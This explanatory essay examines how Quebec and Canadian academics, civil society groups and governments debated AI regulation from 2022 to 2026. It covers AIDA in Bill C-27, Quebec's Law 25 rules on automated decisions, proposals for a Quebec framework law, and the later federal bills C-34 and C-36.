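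Two Quebec documents from the time show little sign that concern about catastrophe had displaced other concerns. Houle mentioned the pause letter in a passage on GPT-4 and gave whole chapters to teaching, employment and law, including an estimate that 10.6 per cent of Canadian jobs could be automated. Marchildon and colleagues wrote of a frantic race towards general AI, AI with the full range of human abilities, but their main chapters concern work, education and the companies that sell the technology. Neither document measures research funding or ministers' time, where a shift might matter more.

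Critics also argued about which present harms deserved attention. Martin, Mussi and colleagues (2024), four of AI's most persistent critics in Quebec, asked in *ChatGPT*, a text in *Relations*, whether people were indignant about the chatbot for the right reasons.

Present harms can also be hard to foresee. McGill University's list of Maclure's interviews includes one on the premature use of chatbots in mental health, a subject that does not fit neatly under the headings of his 2018 article.

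### Would the same rules serve both?

Some, but not all, of the proposed measures would address both catastrophic risk and present harm. Bengio wanted independent audits of AI companies, and Solomun wanted audits before anyone collects data or deploys a system. The same audit could check for both discrimination and dangerous abilities.

Other measures address one danger but do little about the other. Bengio proposed that developers register very large language models with the government once their programming ability passes a threshold, and that they keep the code and parameters of such models off the internet. A small program that wrongly rejects tenants would never reach that threshold. Solomun preferred to start from the European Union's approach, which regulates uses of AI according to their risk. That would cover the tenant program, but it could miss a powerful model that did damage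 during testing, before it was put to any use the law might list. Maclure's plan to update privacy, competition and consumer law, and to tax large web companies to help the sectors they have damaged, could miss such a model too.

The panellists agreed that AI needs international governance. Hugo Loiseau, a political scientist at the Université de Sherbrooke, suggested the nuclear non-proliferation system as a model. But he warned that powerful states would want to control everyone else's AI weapons without accepting limits on their own. Maclure also supported a binding international law, but thought it would be disastrous if national and local governments put off making their own rules in the meantime.

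## What should Quebec put into law?

Maclure's warning that governments should not wait for a treaty is hard to act on in Quebec because the provincial and federal governments share the power to regulate AI. Some of the most detailed arguments about what they should do appeared in open letters, testimony to Parliament and a policy magazine rather than in the opinion pages of *Le Devoir* and *La Presse*.

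### Which government can regulate what?

The part of Canada's constitution that divides powers between Ottawa and the provinces dates from 1867 and does not mention AI, so which government can regulate a system depends largely on what people use it for. Ottawa controls criminal law, banking, telecommunications, and trade between provinces or with other countries. Quebec controls most contracts, consumer protection and employment, as well as schools, hospitals and municipalities. A Quebec grocery chain that sorts job applications with a program therefore answers mostly to Quebec law, while a bank in Quebec using the same program answers mostly to federal law.

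Since 1994, Quebec has had its own privacy law for businesses, which replaces the federal law for most of what companies do inside the province. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are harder to assign to one level of government, because Ottawa could treat them as a matter of interprovincial trade or public danger, while Quebec could regulate how its hospitals, employers and shops use them.

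### What AIDA would have done

François-Philippe Champagne, then the federal innovation minister, tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as one of the three parts of Bill C-27, which was otherwise about privacy. Companies responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, monitor the system, publish a plain description of it and tell the minister if it caused serious harm. AIDA covered interprovincial and international business, but not federal departments.

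The first version left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. Champagne then proposed amendments that listed the kinds of high-impact system, including those used in decisions about employment and health care, and added rules for general-purpose systems.

### Adopt it quickly or rewrite it?

On 18 April 2023, two days before the bill was due back in the House of Commons, Mila circulated an open letter whose signatories asked MPs to "strongly and urgently support" AIDA. The 78 signatories included Bengio, several professors from the Université de Montréal and the University of Alberta, and the heads of several technology companies (Hemmadi, 2023, *Startup executives and researchers sign letter backing Ottawa’s proposed AI law*). They argued that AI was moving too fast for Canada to wait, that AIDA balanced protection with innovation, and that an early law would show businesses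 abroad that they could develop or buy trustworthy systems in Canada. They expected long delays if Parliament did not adopt AIDA before the summer.

In an email seeking signatures for the letter, a Mila executive wrote that Minister Champagne was concerned and had asked his AI advisory council, which Bengio co-chaired, to back the bill. So the letter is poor evidence that researchers influenced the government. The email also named Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several large companies as signatories, but none of them appeared on the final list. A Mila spokesperson said Hinton had withdrawn and the organisers had decided on a shorter list from the AI sector.

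Bengio argued for passing a law quickly in more detail on 5 February 2024, before the House of Commons industry committee. He said that an imperfect law was better than no law or a long delay (Chambre des communes, *Témoignages*, 2024). Because the regulations would take about two years, he wanted some duties to apply as soon as the law passed, starting with his registry of powerful models. Developers would have to give the government details of a system's safety measures and show that it was safe before they finished training it. He thought voluntary codes gave an advantage to companies that ignored them.

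Rick Perkins, a Conservative MP on the committee, doubted that anyone would improve the law later. He said Parliament would probably not return to the subject for five to ten years, and he did not want to give the department a blank cheque in the meantime. Bengio's case is weakest here. A government can change regulations without Parliament, but a fault in the statute itself, such as a regulator with too little independence, could last a decade.

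Catherine Régis, one of the law professors working with Mila, told the same committee that she had wanted binding law for five years and that it was now urgent. But she worried that the new AI commissioner would be closely tied to the federal department that funds the industry. She wanted the commissioner to be independent and able to impose fines, and she wanted citizens to be able to report problems directly. She also asked for assessments of how high-impact systems affect human rights, with part of the results made public.

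On 25 September 2023, another group of critics, made up of 19 organisations and 26 individuals, wrote to Champagne asking him to take AIDA out of C-27 and rework it. ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition, published their letter as *Lettre collective exprimant des réserves concernant la Loi sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). The signatories included Quebec's Ligue des droits et libertés and four academics at Quebec universities: Karine Gentelet of UQO, Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia, Jonathan Roberge of INRS and Renée Sieber of McGill.

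They made five objections:

- AIDA required no assessment of a system's effects on human rights, and C-27 did not recognise privacy as a fundamental right.
- Its key definitions were missing or vague, and a focus on high-impact systems ignored the combined effects of many systems below that threshold.
- The department responsible for developing the AI industry would also regulate it.
- The government had not held a broad public consultation before or after tabling the bill.
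- It should have written rules for the public and private sectors together, and it gave national security agencies a complete exemption.

The complaint about consultation is especially awkward for Ottawa, because even the voluntary Montréal Declaration had gone through public workshops. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who sat on Champagne's advisory council, told Hemmadi that the government had proposed AIDA without consultation. She saw no benefit in being first, declined to sign Mila's letter and later signed the critics' letter. Some businesses also found the bill too vague, but feared it would hold back innovation.

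The critics did not want to start over, and they thought the government could finish a better law by 2025, when it planned to bring AIDA into force anyway. This was too optimistic. By September 2024, Bengio was saying that AIDA was "probably not going to go through", and he blamed technology lobbies for turning governments, researchers and investors against any regulation (Hemmadi, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio says proposed federal AI law stalling is ‘unfortunate’*). C-27 died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*.

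Mila's signatories were therefore right about the delay. But a quick vote may not have protected many people by then, since the regulations would have come into force in 2025 at the earliest. The critics also may not have caused the bill to fail, since it had other opponents in business and in Parliament.

### A framework law for Quebec

In a 2023 article, Maclure and Alexis Morin-Martel, a doctoral student in philosophy at McGill, argued that Parliament needed to adopt C-27 and asked Quebec to lead the provinces by creating its own legislative framework for AI in the fields it controls. The article appeared in *Policy Options*, the magazine of the Montreal research institute IRPP.

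These academics began by arguing that ethics alone is too weak. Large AI companies had adopted nearly 100 codes of ethics in five years, almost all with the same principles, and studies generally found little effect on what the companies did. Maclure and Morin-Martel contrasted this with medicine, where "First, do no harm" guides doctors partly because laws and a professional order turn it into precise duties, such as obtaining a patient's free and informed consent. Most people who build AI belong to no such order, so each company can decide what transparency means. It can also use a code to persuade the public that no law is needed.

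This is a large concession to critics who see AI ethics as a way of legitimising the industry. But Maclure and Morin-Martel replied that ethics can also guide lawmakers when technology changes faster than the law, and that their own reasons for wanting binding rules were ethical. They did not say what a Quebec law should contain.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the provincial government, reached a similar conclusion. The government had asked it to lead a public reflection on AI, and in February 2024 it published *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), which recommended a framework law. Maclure and Morin-Martel had mentioned that this work was already under way, so the timing is no reason to credit them with the recommendation.

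Recent history supports acting in Quebec. The province already has Law 25, while Ottawa has tried three times in six years to modernise its own privacy law for businesses, and the first two bills died. But a Quebec framework law would have little authority over banks or telephone companies, and Quebec would struggle to supervise alone how a California company trains its models.

### A refused loan and a refused job

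Suppose a woman in Sherbrooke applies for a car loan at her caisse, a branch of the Desjardins financial cooperative, which operates under Quebec law. A program refuses her application, and no employee looks at it.

Law 25 added section 12.1 to Quebec's privacy law for businesses to cover such cases. Since September 2023, the section has applied to decisions based exclusively on the automated processing of personal information. The caisse must tell her that a program made the decision no later than when it tells her the result. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information the program used, the reasons and the main factors and parameters behind the decision, and her right to have that information corrected. It must then give her a chance to present her observations to an employee who can review the decision.

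This could be enough if the program used a debt she has already repaid, because she can find the mistake, correct it and ask someone to look again. If the caisse ignores these duties, Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can fine it up to 10 million dollars or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Public bodies have almost identical duties under a separate law.

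But section 12.1 does not entitle her to the loan, or even to a fresh decision. It also covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing. Suppose she applies for a job at a local factory, where a program ranks 300 candidates and a recruiter glances at the list before rejecting everyone below the top 20. The section probably does not apply, because a person took part in the decision.

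An explanation of one refusal may not reveal discrimination either. Quebec's human rights charter forbids discrimination in hiring, but an applicant needs some way to detect it. Using hiring as an example, Ignacio Cofone, then a law professor at McGill, told the House of Commons committee that it is very hard to know whether one person was denied a job because of a biased program, but easier to see that the program treats a whole group worse. AIDA had a separate provision on bias but defined harm as something an individual suffers, and Cofone wanted the definition to include harm to groups. He also wanted courts to be able to award compensation, because no regulator could watch everything.

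AIDA would have protected the applicant more before the refusal than after it. If the business crossed provincial borders, whoever built or managed the hiring program would have had to look for bias and reduce it. The applicant could have read a general description of the system, but AIDA would not have given her a personal explanation or a right to compensation. Régis and the collective letter's signatories wanted changes that would have added a study of the program's effects on human rights and a more independent regulator. Bengio's registry would not have covered a program like this.

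A Quebec framework law could fill the gaps that Law 25 leaves. Maclure and Morin-Martel left the details open, but the law could require tests for bias before a local employer uses a program, and cover decisions in which a person only approves the program's choice. Someone who applies to a bank instead of a caisse would still depend mainly on federal law, and the current federal privacy law has no section on automated decisions comparable to Law 25's.

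### What the governments did

Quebec started with its own administration in 2024, when the ministry in charge of digital affairs issued ten principles for the use of AI by public bodies, including fairness, transparency and responsibility. These principles matter to someone who applies for student aid, but they do not govern how a caisse or a factory uses AI.

The end of Bill C-27 left the question of a federal AI law unresolved. The CSQ (2025), a Quebec union federation, asked for a framework law during the federal election campaign that April. In October, the new government instead held a 30-day consultation on a national AI strategy.

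OBVIA took part in the government consultation on AI. In *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Saba and Langlois noted that only 12.2 per cent of Canadian businesses said they used AI and only 40 per cent of Canadians thought AI products did more good than harm. They argued that trust comes from strict oversight rather than better communication. They wanted AI-generated content to be traceable, producers and distributors of digital information to be accountable, and public contracts to include environmental criteria. To prevent discrimination at work, they recommended greater awareness and negotiation between employers and workers. A legal duty to test hiring programs would help job applicants more.

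Saba and Langlois also wrote that OBVIA had contributed to Bill 82, a Quebec law on digital identity adopted on 23 October 2025. This is their own account, but Langlois sat on the ministry's advisory committee, so she could have influenced the law directly. An opinion piece published before a law is much weaker evidence of influence, because the government may have acted for other reasons.

Other academics and civil society groups refused to take part in the federal consultation. In Amnistie internationale's *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (31 October 2025), they wrote that the consultation looked like an attempt to give public legitimacy to a decision already made in private. They listed many present harms, including discriminatory hiring systems and refused mortgages, but did not all agree on remedies. Their three demands concerned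 only the consultation: a deadline of 2 February 2026, a more representative task force and a less biased survey. Much of this repeated the complaint about AIDA.

The strategy, AI for All, came out in 2026 and promised targeted laws to address AI's risks, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Two bills followed in June. Under Bill C-34, companies that offer AI chatbots would have a duty to act responsibly, including by taking measures against harmful content and having protocols for users at risk of suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada said in L'Écho de Laval's *Un premier pas positif du gouvernement fédéral vers la réglementation de l'IA* that the bill's value would depend heavily on the details.

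Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses, and it matters more to the woman at the bank. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*, the bill includes duties for automated decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect" on a person, and companies would have to describe their use of systems that make such decisions in their privacy policies. It also recognises privacy as a fundamental right, which the signatories of the 2023 collective letter had found missing from C-27. But it contains no separate AI statute, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

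Neither bill was law in August 2026, and Parliament could not act on them until MPs returned on 21 September, as the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported. Even if both had passed by December, Canada would have had rules for chatbots and privacy but no general AI law. A new general bill would have had to pass both houses in under three months, so Canada almost certainly had no such law at the start of December 2026.

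Quebec probably had no framework law either. A month before the provincial election of 5 October 2026, its main parties still disagreed about the place of AI in society and the state (Hébert-Bernier, 2026, *Élections : quelle place pour l'IA au Québec?*). After the election, the new members had at most two months to pass a framework law. In August, four of the parties agreed on a code of conduct for their own use of AI in politics, which IVADO (2026) helped write. They promised not to use AI to mislead voters.
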